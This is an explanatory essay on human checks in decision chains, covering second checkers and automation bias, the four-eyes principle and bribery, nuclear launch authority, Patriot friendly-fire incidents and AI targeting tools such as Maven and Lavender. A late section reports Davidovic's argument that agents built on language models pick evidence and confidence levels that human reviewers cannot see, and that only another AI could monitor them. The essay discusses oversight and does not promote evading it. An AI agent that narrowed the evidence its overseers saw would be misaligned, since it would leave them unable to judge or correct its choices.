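The experiment's design partly explains the result. The co-pilots had 75 multiplication problems to do while they watched, and only the pilot could press the buttons. They were also students earning course credit. Skitka mentions a companion study with real pilots, in which the errors persisted in two-person crews, but it had no solo pilots for comparison. However, second checkers in real offices usually have other work to do too, so the experiment may be realistic in that respect.

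Instructing some participants that they *must* verify what the aid told them did not significantly reduce errors, and neither did showing some the word "Verify" beside every instruction. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand, and how to avoid them, reduced the number of wrong instructions followed to 2.59, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but had no effect on missed events.

Another experiment in the same report shows that a machine can make a person less vigilant, just as a colleague might. Skitka had 80 students do a similar task, half of them with an automated aid. Of the six events that the aid missed, students who had it overlooked 2.44 on average, against 0.18 for those without it. Over all 100 events, however, the students with the aid got about 89 right, against 84 for the others. The automated checker improved overall accuracy but made students much less likely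 to catch the events it missed, so adding one does more harm than good if those are the events that matter.

None of these participants had any reason to want the errors. Banks and public offices also use the two-person rule, called the four-eyes principle, to guard against bribery, on the theory that a briber would have to corrupt both people. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested this theory with 192 participants in Munich.

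In the game, a briber could offer money to an official, who could accept or refuse it. An official who accepted could then keep the money without helping, or do the briber a favour at a small cost to himself and a large cost to the public. In some sessions two officials decided together. If they disagreed twice, they could exchange messages for a minute. If they still disagreed, the bribe was refused or, if they had already accepted it, the favour was withheld, so each official had a veto over the corrupt deal.

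A single official completed the corrupt deal 25% of the time. Two officials deciding independently at that rate would have completed it about 6% of the time. The actual pairs completed it 47% of the time when each received the full bribe, and 42% when they split it.

Schikora's explanation is that pairs were better at working out what was in their interest. The same people played ten rounds together, so officials who returned favours could expect more bribes, and pairs saw this more readily than individuals did. The result is a little less bleak than it looks, because cases where a single official took the bribe and did nothing for it also counted as failed deals. Some of what the second official removed was therefore officials cheating bribers, not honesty. The public still lost more, because the favour did the most damage.

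The evidence on the four eyes principle, which requires a second person to approve a decision, is mixed and thin. In a student seminar paper, *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four Eyes Principle*, Horten counts two experiments in which the rule increased corruption and one, by Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, in which it reduced corruption. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch put the second person on the briber's side and found less bribery when people played repeatedly, but no effect when they played once. The rule may therefore be more useful in a company that requires two managers to approve unusual payments than in the agency that receives those payments.

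Checkers can also influence each other for the better. Milgram's participants were far more likely to stop after watching two others refuse. Discussion may make a pair more or less honest, and Schikora's officials had a financial reason to be dishonest.

### Can an extra checker make things worse?

The pairs in the cockpit experiment were no better than individuals. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued that extra people can leave an organisation worse off. He wrote *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) after the September 11 attacks, when American officials were adding guards at nuclear sites, and warned that more guards might produce less security. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints long passages of his argument, which has three parts.

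Sagan illustrates the first with the engines on an airliner. An extra engine can keep the plane up if the others stop, but it can also catch fire and destroy the others. He assumed that 40% of engine failures would be destructive. If each engine also fails one time in ten, which is an exaggerated rate, a plane with one engine crashes 10% of the time, a plane with two 8.2%, and a plane with three 11.5%. Similarly, each extra guard might be working for the attackers.

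This applies only partly to checkers, who don't have a guard's keys and gun. When everyone in the chain must approve an order, a dishonest checker can fail to stop a bad one but cannot send one alone. The danger returns if the new checker also gets a login that can edit the supplier file, but it then comes from that access rather than from the number of people who sign.

Sagan's second mechanism is "social shirking", in which people do less because they expect others to make up for it. Engineers overlook it, he says, because machine parts, unlike people, aren't aware of their backups. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. In the payments office, a lone checker passes 60% of bad orders. If two checkers each relax enough to pass 77%, together they still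 pass about 60%, so the second adds nothing even though each catches more than half as many bad orders as a lone checker would.

The third is overcompensation, or taking more risks because a backup exists. If having two checkers makes the treasurer careless enough to issue two bad orders in 100 instead of one, the office lets through 72 bad orders in 10,000, up from 60 with one checker. Sagan's example is the space shuttle Challenger, lost in January 1986 after two rubber seals in a booster joint failed in the cold. He argues that the booster manufacturer's managers stopped supporting a launch delay when a NASA official reminded them of the second seal. Others blame pressure to launch, or a gradual acceptance of known risks. In any case, the seals were correlated checkers, because the same cold stiffened both.

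In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, accepted that guards affect one another but objected to Sagan's numbers. Sagan had supposed that each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Starting from 75%, that makes two guards the best number, with a combined effectiveness of 84%, and six guards useless. If each addition instead cuts effectiveness by 15% of its current level, combined effectiveness climbs to about 92% at five guards and then falls slowly. With cuts of 5%, it rises to nearly 100% and stays there for any guard force of ordinary size. Nobody had public data to show which curve was right. Bunn added that people can be braver in larger groups, and that a very small force may not have enough people to run a two-person rule.

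Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, also thought that the pitfalls had received too much emphasis. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, built a computer simulation of a guard force in which infiltrators could make security fall as guards were added. Shirking wasted effort and worsened that problem, but overcompensation alone did not cause a fall. Because he built the simulation from Sagan's hypotheses, it shows which of the proposed effects could be enough to do harm, but not how strong they are at a real plant.

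For an office, Yellman's most useful distinction is between failures that set off other failures and failures that share an outside cause, because the two need different remedies. If the second checker is less careful after seeing the first one's signature, the office can hide the signature until both have decided. If both rely on the same altered supplier file, hiding signatures doesn't help, and one of them needs to work from the original contract.

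Bunn's answer to the missing data was to collect it from the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already had to stage. Similarly, Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of cases with trusted answers to find the mistakes that AI judges share. A payments office could plant 100 false orders and count how many of those passed by the first checker are stopped by the second. If the first passes 60, an equally good and independent second checker should stop 24 of them. One who copies the first checker's verdict half the time and judges independently otherwise should stop 12, and an identical copy will stop none. Guards probably don't shirk in a mock attack because they know it is a test, so the office should not announce its own tests. Even then, the results would cover only the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant.

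## Who can stop a nuclear launch order, and how did that change?

America's land-based nuclear missiles are subject to a two-person rule. Each crew has two officers in an underground launch centre, who must turn their keys in unison. The switches are 12 feet apart, according to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*, so one person can't turn both. The rule protects against an officer who wants to start a war, but not against a president who does. Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, describes it as denying control of the weapons to any single person "other than the president".

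Bruce Blair worked in one of those launch centres in Montana in the early 1970s and later became a leading researcher on how launch orders travel. Most of the official procedures are secret, so the public record depends heavily on his work and on retired officials who have confirmed parts of it.

### From the president to the silo

A launch order can begin when warning officers tell the president that missiles are on their way, or when the president calls the military unprompted. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives a timetable for the first case, in which Russian missiles take about 30 minutes to arrive.

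| Minutes after the Russian launch | Step | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Satellites detect the missiles, and warning crews report how confident they are | Warning crews |
| 4–17 | Officers brief the president, who may consult advisers and chooses a response | The president |
| 17–18 | The president tells the Pentagon war room and proves his identity with a code | War-room staff, if the code is wrong |
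| 18–20 | The war room writes the order and sends it to the crews | War-room staff, by refusing to send it |
| 20–22 | The crews check the order's codes and send launch signals | The crews, if enough of them refuse |
| 22–27 | The missiles leave their silos | Nobody |

A military aide stays near the president with the "football", a briefcase containing a menu of prepared strikes. Knight-Boyle points out in *All the King's Weapons* that the law doesn't require the president to consult anyone before choosing one. Senior advisers join a conference call if someone reaches them in time. Blair reports that in some exercises and real alerts nobody reached them, which left the president alone with the head of Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for nuclear forces.

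The president's code, on a card called the "biscuit", only proves the president's identity. The military holds the codes that unlock and launch the weapons. Once officers in the war room have confirmed the president's identity, they prepare a message of about 150 characters containing those codes, the chosen plan and the launch time. A one-star general or admiral runs the war room, but the senior officer on a normal shift is a colonel. That colonel may be the last person in the sequence to have heard the president's reasons. If the colonel refused to send the message, the president could try another command centre, because several have the same codes.

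The message goes straight to the submarines, bombers and missile crews. Strategic Command receives it at the same moment, so its commander normally has no chance to hold it back. The crews compare the codes in the message with those in their safes. If the codes match, they know that the order is authentic, but not why it was given. On a submarine, four officers must take part, and the missiles are ready in about 15 minutes. Land-based missiles can launch two minutes after the order arrives.

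Five two-officer crews share control of each squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and launching them takes "votes" from two crews. Three whole crews, or six of the ten officers, could therefore refuse without preventing the launch. Four officers could block it from the ground, but only if each sat in a different launch centre, because a crew cannot vote unless both its officers take part.

As an illustration, if each officer independently had a one-in-five chance of refusing, a given crew would turn its keys 64% of the time, but the squadron would launch 94% of the time. If all five crews had to vote to launch, it would launch only 11% of the time. In Sah and Stiglitz's terms, the two officers in a launch centre form a hierarchy, while the five crews are close to a polyarchy.

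The same arrangement is very good at stopping officers from launching without orders. If one officer in a thousand were willing to do so, two willing pairs would be on duty in the same squadron about once in 100 billion shifts. These officers would still need the unlock codes, which Minuteman crews have had to receive from higher command since 1977.

The Air Force planned for refusals too. *The myth of the big red button*, an article by Wiese for the Air Force's website, quotes a code controller who says that several launch centres can override one that tries to inhibit an authorised launch. If all the crews on the ground failed, an aircraft could launch the missiles. Wiese adds that the Personnel Reliability Program, which screens everyone who works with the weapons but not the president, excludes people who might launch without orders and also people "less likely to turn keys when ordered".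 The crews' incidental veto is a defect in this system, and the Air Force has worked to remove it.

### How orders came to skip the middle

Senior commanders once had more power over nuclear weapons, including the power to use them. Under Eisenhower, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* told certain commanders they could use nuclear weapons to defend the United States and its forces when there was clearly no time for the president to decide. In 1961 the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned Kennedy that a subordinate who couldn't reach him might start a thermonuclear war. Later presidents cut back these permissions and ended them in the early 1990s. Centralising control therefore took authority away from people who could wrongly start a war as well as from people who could stop one.

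The route for orders changed in the early 1970s. David Packard, the deputy defence secretary, wanted to revise Defense Department Directive 5100.30, which had governed the military's worldwide command system since 1962. Colonel W. H. Nutting's record of one meeting, *Command and Control Briefing Presented to DEPSECDEF 3 Sept 1971* (1971), notes Packard's concern that "too many people are in the act" and that messages passed through too many communications nodes. He wanted orders to go directly to the forces, bypassing the CINCs, the senior commanders in charge of regions or types of force.

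Officers noticed that the revision would also affect who could object. Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his *Admiral Diary* (1971) on 24 September that if the Chiefs, who headed the armed services, were unreasonable, they could insist on debating every directive and "effectively block it". That afternoon he persuaded Packard to count the Chiefs among the "national command authorities" when they were advising on orders. The concession didn't last. *Global Alert in Less Than Three Minutes* (1974), an article in the Pentagon magazine Commanders Digest, defines those authorities as only the president and the defence secretary, or their deputies and successors.

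The published wording describes two routes. The chain of command ran from the president to the defence secretary, then through the Joint Chiefs to the CINCs. The "channel of communication" for the nuclear war plan ran from the top through the chairman to the "executing commanders", which the magazine does not define. Blair explains in an e-mail, reproduced in *The President and the Bomb, Part III* (Wellerstein, 2017), that the aim was to reach the individual commanders of submarines, bombers and land-based missiles directly from the war room, and that even the CINCs "became less critical in execution". Everyone kept their post, as in the payments office when the treasurer got a direct line to the clerk.

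Packard had good reasons for wanting this. According to Blair, commanders had spent money on their own networks and neglected the national one, so Packard feared that the command system would collapse under attack and make retaliation impossible. Packard also reminded reporters of the *Pueblo*, an American ship that North Korea seized in 1968 while messages about it went astray.

Missile flight times were another reason to shorten the route. Blair (2020), in *Loose cannons*, explains that planners had to fit warning, decision and launch into the 30 minutes a Soviet missile needed to cross the world, or the 10 to 15 minutes needed by one launched from a submarine. An extra headquarters would take some of that time and could add errors. Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command mistakenly passed on a practice launch order as a real one.

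Officials decided to take intermediate commanders out of the path of a launch order, and they did it for speed and survival. The surviving papers don't show that Packard wanted to prevent refusals, but Moorer's diary shows that at least one person drafting the new rules understood that someone who must pass on an order can also block it.

The new channel had its first big test in October 1973, during the Arab–Israeli war. Commanders Digest reports that when Defence Secretary James Schlesinger put American forces on global alert, all the major commands received the order in under three minutes. In Montana, Blair and his crewmate took out their launch keys and codes and waited. Blair learned only later that President Nixon had gone to bed and that Schlesinger, Henry Kissinger and a few others had ordered the alert without him. Although an alert is much less serious than a launch, the crews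 could not tell who had ordered it.

### Hering's question and Schlesinger's instruction

While training as a missile launch officer in California, Major Harold Hering asked how he could know that an order to launch was lawful and had come from a sane president. He wasn't satisfied with the answers and kept asking, so the Air Force removed him. In *The President and the Bomb*, Wellerstein (2016) argues that Hering's superiors could accept that a president might be unfit, but could not let crews question orders without weakening the threat of retaliation. Congress discussed the case in 1976, in what Wellerstein calls its only serious hearings on the subject up to that time, but left the president with sole authority to order a launch.

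The defence secretary is only a nominal check on a launch order, though many people, including specialists, believed he was a real one. A 1986 law puts the secretary in the chain of command between the president and the senior commanders, but lets the president direct otherwise. The historian Wellerstein had thought that the secretary might be needed to pass on a launch order. He changed his mind after finding Air Force doctrine from 2015 that leaves the secretary out, and after William Perry, a former defence secretary, told him plainly that the secretary had no place in the nuclear chain of command.

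According to Knight-Boyle, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger became so worried about Nixon's behaviour in 1974 that he told officers to seek approval from him or Kissinger before carrying out a nuclear order from the president. The evidence is shaky. Blair places the instruction before the October 1973 alert, and Wellerstein doubted in 2016 that Schlesinger gave it at all, although a *New York Times* obituary says that Schlesinger confirmed it years later. In January 2021 General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, asked officers to call him if President Trump gave a nuclear order. Neither man had the legal authority to stop such an order, so officers could have ignored them both, and the arrangements depended on who held the posts.

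### False alarms

The clearest cases of people stopping a nuclear error come from the warning side, where officers judge whether an attack is real. In one case, a phone call woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, with news that 220 Soviet missiles were in flight. In a second call, he heard that the number was 2,200. Brzezinski later told Blair that his biggest worry was how to convince a groggy president that the attack was real. He was about to call Carter when he learned in a third call that it was a false alarm.

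Blair dates this to 1979 and blames a defective computer chip, but the chip failed in June 1980. The November 1979 error occurred when simulated attack data got into the live computers at NORAD, the North American air defence command. In either case, Brzezinski was ready to pass the error on, and people below him in the chain of command caught it.

Blair writes that in the two scariest false alarms of the Cold War, which he doesn't date, the warning crews took eight minutes to cancel the alert instead of the three the rules allowed, and their superiors fired them on the spot. He also says that none of the close calls of that period reached a president. More recently, the spread of missile testing in Asia has led officers to notify presidents of ambiguous launches on several occasions, so officers below the president now screen out fewer alarms.

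Soviet Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty on 26 September 1983 when a new satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm. A real first strike would hardly have consisted of five missiles, and the ground radars had not confirmed the launch. The satellite had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. Wellerstein cites Petrov as an officer who departed from regulations to avoid escalation, but cautions that such acts are improvised and nobody should rely on them.

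Petrov disbelieved a machine, which is probably easier than disobeying a superior, and he had other evidence to compare it with. The American system also compares data from heat-sensing satellites with data from ground radars. Because the two work on different physical principles, the same fault is unlikely to affect both, so their errors are much less correlated than those of two checkers reading one supplier file. But the radars only detect the missiles 10 to 15 minutes after launch, and a president may decide before then. Launch crews can use their codes to check whether an order is authentic, but they have no second source to check whether the attack it responds to is real.

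The time limits also weaken the president as a check on false warnings. In some scenarios the president hears a 30-second briefing and then has about six minutes to decide. Blair quotes General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, who said that in practice the military had built a system that pushed the president towards launching before the first enemy warheads arrived. But American policy lets presidents wait out an attack and retaliate with the forces that survive, as Dumbacher notes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*. Blair argued that waiting works only if the command system survives too, which he doubted.

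The Soviet Union also feared losing its leaders in a first strike, so it built a system called Perimeter, which went on duty in 1985. According to Soviet officers who later described it, leaders could activate it in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership was lost, a small crew in a deep bunker could fire rockets that would broadcast launch orders to the remaining missiles. Soviet designers had considered a fully automatic version, but the system that entered service kept the crew.

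Perimeter may have made a hasty launch less likely, since leaders who doubted a warning could wait, knowing that retaliation would still be possible. The crew's value as a check is harder to judge. They would have known that bombs had gone off and that Moscow was silent, which is more than an American missile crew would know, but they would also have had orders for that situation.

### Would officers refuse today?

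General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, thinks officers at the command centre would refuse an illegal launch order. Military law obliges them to refuse an order that is clearly illegal. He also finds it implausible that they would simply comply if the president called out of the blue, when there would be no incoming missiles and so no need to hurry. Kehler told Knight-Boyle that the officers would ask what was happening and bring in senior advisers. Their job at first would be to say they needed more information, without saying no.

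This would be a veto by delay, like Colonel Kim's questions about the helicopters in Seoul, and it works only if the president needs the people who ask the questions. In *Worried about POTUS Nuclear Weapons Authorization?*, Kurtz (2024), the head of a nuclear studies department at an Air Force base, is confident that the president does need them, because he can't launch anything by himself. Kurtz points to senior officials who resigned under Trump over matters of principle, and adds that if a president fired one officer after another to find one who would obey, the news would spread fast. But the officials he names left over ordinary policy disputes and had days or weeks to think, whereas a prepared strike takes minutes.

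Blair objected to such assurances for several reasons. Strategic Command could try to cancel an order after the war room had sent it, but would almost certainly be too late. The generals who promised to resist spoke only of illegal orders, which leaves out lawful but disastrous ones. Military lawyers have already approved the strikes on the president's menu for certain circumstances, so an officer who called one illegal would have to argue that those circumstances did not apply. Laboratory evidence on obedience gives little reason to expect much resistance from people who only pass an order on.

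Both sides could be right about different situations. An unprompted order in peacetime would alarm everyone who heard it, and there are probably enough people in the war room and on the conference call for someone to stall. During a war, the same order might look reasonable. Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon nuclear planner, told Knight-Boyle that he wasn't very worried about a president going mad in peacetime, but that there is little protection against one who is "erratic in a war". His example was a strike that would kill seven million Russian civilians to save 170 million Americans, which a lawyer could defend as proportionate.

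Even outside a crisis, officers who objected to a launch order would have to improvise. Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, concluded from 2017 Senate testimony that the military had no formal procedure for dealing with a president who insists on a launch. In his view, counting on officers to disobey means hoping the system will "break in a way that would be convenient".

The law and security scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman have proposed replacing this improvised veto with a formal one. Before a first strike, the defence secretary would have to confirm that the order came from the president, and the attorney general would have to certify that it was legal. Blair considered this one of the strongest proposals of its kind, partly because it would also protect against a forged order. He warned that the attorney general could become a rubber stamp unless someone settled the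 legal questions in advance.

There are serious arguments for leaving authority with one person. Wellerstein explains that an enemy might hope to disable a system with two decision-makers by killing one of them, and that a country whose missiles are vulnerable may have no time for a second opinion. Giving the military a veto would also weaken civilian control of the armed forces. But the arguments about speed mostly concern retaliation, and they are much weaker when the United States would be striking first and has time to think. Betts and Waxman's proposal addresses that case, but Congress has not adopted it.

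### Human control and AI

The United States has promised to keep people involved in launching nuclear weapons. In its 2022 nuclear review, the Biden administration said it would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use them. In the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress made it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human actions to carry out such a decision. In November 2024 Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Dumbacher, who worked on that commitment while in government, regards it as a safeguard against handing the decision to machines.

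The Biden-Xi statement and the American statute preserve human roles at different points in the chain of command. The statement covers only the decision to launch, so a president acting alone would satisfy it even if software ran the war room and missiles launched automatically on receiving a valid code. The statute also covers the steps that follow. But turning a key is a positive human action even if the person turning it can't judge the order, and missile crews currently have almost no means of judging one.

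Only the 2022 review explicitly covers the information that reaches the president. Dumbacher expects AI to appear in early warning, intelligence and war planning sooner than in launch control, and considers false information the main danger. She also notes that good training data for a warning system are hard to produce, and there has never been a real missile attack on the United States to learn from. Petrov and the American crews worked in early warning. If a machine there produced a high-confidence assessment within three minutes, an officer who wanted eight would find the extra time even harder to justify.

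## What happened to the staff checks between a target list and a strike?

More people usually handle a conventional strike than a nuclear launch order, and they know more about the reasons for it. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps practises the whole sequence in exercises. Soldiers find possible targets, identify and locate them, filter out any that are unlawful or invalid, rank the rest, assign them to units and fire, and someone can object at every step.

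| Step | Who can object | An objection they might raise |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and identifying | Analyst | That is a fuel truck, not a missile launcher |
| Checking the intelligence | Intelligence officer | All three reports come from the same informant |
| Legal review | Military lawyer | The strike would kill too many civilians for what it would achieve |
| Approval | Commander | The target isn't worth the risk tonight |
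| Firing | Pilot or gun crew | There are children in the yard |

The legal check is weaker than a second signature because the lawyer only advises and the commander decides. The crew's veto depends on what they can see. A pilot circling a house may notice children there, but a sailor launching a cruise missile at coordinates can't see the target.

These checks take time. In 2016 the Joint Chiefs' manual on developing targets ran to 230 pages (Aftergood, 2016, *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*). An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, describes an officer who has 90 seconds to accept or reject a target recommended by an ally's AI system, and a legal officer who gets 30 of those seconds.

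### Firing unless someone objects

Armed forces stopped requiring prior approval by default in air and missile defence decades ago, because a missile can arrive before anyone has approved a response. The US Navy calls its version command by negation. The admiral in charge of a group of ships hands air defence to a subordinate commander, who acts on his own judgement, reports what he is doing and carries on unless the admiral objects. The subordinate doesn't need the admiral's approval to fire, but he can still decide not to.

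A computer can take the subordinate's place in the Army's Patriot air defence system. In semi-automatic mode (level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale), Patriot fires only if the operator authorises the shot, but in automatic mode (level 6), it fires unless the operator stops it.

In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, describes how the Army came to rely on the system's automatic mode. The contractor's engineers had adapted the mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates lower down, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. When the Army fielded it in 1984, the official guidance was not to use automatic mode. Crews switched it on in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraq's ballistic missiles left too little time for manual engagement. The Army was pleased with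 the results and kept using it. Hawley wrote a paper warning against this in 1992, but it had no effect. Meanwhile, the Army assigned less experienced crews and gave them less training.

During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Register (2004) quotes the British defence ministry's finding that the Americans had mistaken the plane for an Iraqi missile that homes in on radar. In a second engagement, a Patriot missile destroyed a US Navy F-18 and killed its pilot.

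The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the defence secretary, cautioned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes, but it identified three shortfalls. The electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Air defence units shared little information, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic", and operators were trained to trust the software. The first two made the third worse, because an operator who doubted the computer had little other evidence to check it against.

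The Board also pointed out how many friendly aircraft were in the sky. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days. Over the same period, Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and the Board judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably so. Patriot units wrongly shot down two friendly aircraft, about one per 20,000 sorties, but these shootdowns made up two of Patriot's 11 engagements. Firing by default makes sense when nearly everything approaching is hostile, which was not the case in Iraq.

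After the Tornado was lost, commanders tried to restore a check by leaving Patriot in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until someone made them ready. Then radar interference produced a false missile track. The officer directing the battalion ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare, and the first available one fired. There was no missile to intercept, and the interceptor hit the F-18 instead. According to Hawley, the officer either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot in the rush.

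The Army had therefore chosen to reverse the default, and it reconsidered only after three airmen died. The Air Force, which controlled Patriot units in the field, then barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this in effect removed Patriot from combat, because a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask for permission. Iraq happened to fire no more of them. The Army later added oversight of firing decisions and taught trainees to question the system's classifications, but did not lengthen training much. According to a 2003 Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), some of the skills officers needed to track what was in the air had weakened over 12 years of training mainly for ballistic missiles.

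### Twenty people instead of two thousand

Attacking targets on the ground usually allows more time, and here automation has mainly reduced the number of people involved. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon, uses AI to flag possible targets in satellite and drone images, shows them on a shared map, and passes strike requests up the chain of command. Probasco reports that in exercises the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven and roughly 20 people to match the performance of the American targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 people and is widely considered the most efficient in US military history.

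Most of those 2,000 people were probably not checking targets. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, quotes Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, as saying that before such software people spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If that rough figure applied to the 2003 cell, its analysis amounted to the full-time work of about 60 people. Twenty people who only analyse would do a third as much, which is a much smaller drop than the one from 2,000 staff to 20.

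But people gathering data can notice problems too. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, recalled that staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. That was tedious and must have introduced errors, but each transfer also gave someone a chance to question a detection, such as a launcher parked beside a clinic. The payments clerk had the same kind of incidental veto, and nobody measured how often targeting staff used theirs. Probasco says that the Corps's commander judged Maven's progress by how efficient targeting was. The comparison with 2003 therefore shows that 20 people could keep up the pace, but not that they would stop as many bad targets.

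Army leaders hope that units will eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people divided those decisions among themselves, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. Adding a second reviewer for every target would cut that to 36 seconds.

American forces used Maven in a real operation at least as early as 2019, when they killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, according to Just Security. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every regional command had it by March 2026. In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran that year, Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before Maven. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, more modestly described the campaign as nearly "double the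 scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026).

These totals count the targets struck. The number of targets that reviewers rejected would be better evidence of whether the checks still worked. On the first day, a strike hit an elementary school, and Iranian media reported 175 deaths. *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) attributes the choice of target to the language model in Maven, but its evidence is thin, and the headline of one article it cites suggests that AI was wrongly blamed. If the school was on a target list, every later check failed too, whether a person or software had put it there.

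### Lavender and Gospel

The most disputed claims about rushed review concern Israel's war in Gaza. Israeli forces used a system called Lavender to help identify people as suspected militants, and another, Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), to recommend buildings and other sites to bomb. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* that the army had relied heavily on lists from such systems. Some decisions reportedly took as little as 20 seconds. *The Autonomous Conductor?*, from the Canadian peace organisation Project Ploughshares, says review in practice amounted to confirming that the person was male.

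The Israeli military denies this. The Cove quotes the military as saying that Lavender is "a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", that its systems are "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it" and that the report's figures are "baseless in fact". Outsiders have not been able to settle the dispute because the officers are anonymous and the military's procedures are largely secret.

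The system reportedly listed up to 37,000 people, with an error rate of about 10%. At 20 seconds each, one person could review the whole list in about five working weeks. About 3,700 entries would be wrong, and checking that each person was male would catch only those where the system had picked out a woman, not those where it had wrongly marked a man as a militant, which is presumably the more common mistake. If the report is right, this check could not have caught most errors, and more time would have helped the reviewers only if they had also had other information to examine.

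The Cove argues that the dispute over numbers matters less than it seems, because an army using such lists at scale needs written rules for human review whether a review takes 20 seconds or 200. That is true, but the numbers still matter, since a reviewer with 200 seconds could at least open the file.

### Can people check what an agent has selected?

The philosopher Davidovic argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) that even an unhurried review may achieve little. The "kill chain" is the military term for the steps from finding a target to striking it. Her argument concerns AI agents that run on language models and combine drone video, radar, intercepted messages and written reports into one picture. She acknowledges it is unclear how far armies have got with such agents, but the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for them "from campaign planning to kill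 chain execution".

Older fusion software follows thresholds that people set in advance. Suppose a commander tells an agent to find which of several trucks is carrying a hostage. The agent decides which sensors to use, which of two conflicting reports to believe, how much confidence is enough and when to ask a person. It may accept lower confidence because it has a record from an earlier mission of tree shade changing a vehicle's apparent colour. The commander receives a conclusion without having made any of these choices.

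Davidovic proposes, as a minimum standard, that human judgement form part of the explanation of why one target was hit and not another. She compares the commander to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer passed on the evidence against him but left out a video that proved his alibi. The prosecutor signed the papers, but the officer's selection of evidence explains the mistake. She calls a final human sign-off on an agent's selection "window-dressing".

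She considers two other points where people might exercise judgement. Designers and testers do so in advance, but an agent that revises its own plan may end up far from anything they intended. People could also monitor the agent as it works, but she thinks only another AI system could keep up with it, and people would then be judging the monitoring system instead of the target.

The comparison with the prosecutor applies to human staffs too. Commanders have always depended on what analysts chose to show them, and the analysts often had what Aghion and Tirole call real authority. Agents would change who does the selecting. A large staff includes people who can disagree with one another, and a lawyer can telephone an analyst to ask what the report left out, just as the prosecutor could have asked whether there was any video.

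Davidovic's conclusion therefore seems right for reviewers who see only the agent's summary. An intelligence officer, a lawyer and a commander who all rely on it will tend to miss the same errors, however carefully each one reads. The conclusion seems too strong for a reviewer who can open the original footage and has time to watch it. The Cove proposes questions for legal officers, starting with whether the target is lawful on evidence "independent of the AI". It also suggests requiring a second person's approval for riskier strikes. That approval would add much more if the second person had to answer the first question separately.

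### The case for the software

Probasco describes the old process as manual and full of chances for error, from collecting the data to granting permission. CSIS notes that in Iraq and Afghanistan some drones filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage. In 2022 a satellite company estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to examine a single day of its images. Analysts cannot object to what they never see, so software that directs them to the right images may create checks that did not exist before.

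Shared software can also give more people a chance to object. The U.S. Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* explains that Maven shows the whole staff new detections in real time. Two of the three shortfalls behind the Patriot shootdowns were failures to identify aircraft and share information, and better data fusion might have helped with both.

Maven can also store strike damage assessments, which makes mistakes easier to trace. The Cove proposes a review after each AI-recommended strike that would record the model, its stated confidence and what people did to verify the target. If reviewers also recorded the targets they rejected, a commander could see whether the rejection rate fell as the pace increased, which a record of approvals alone would not show.

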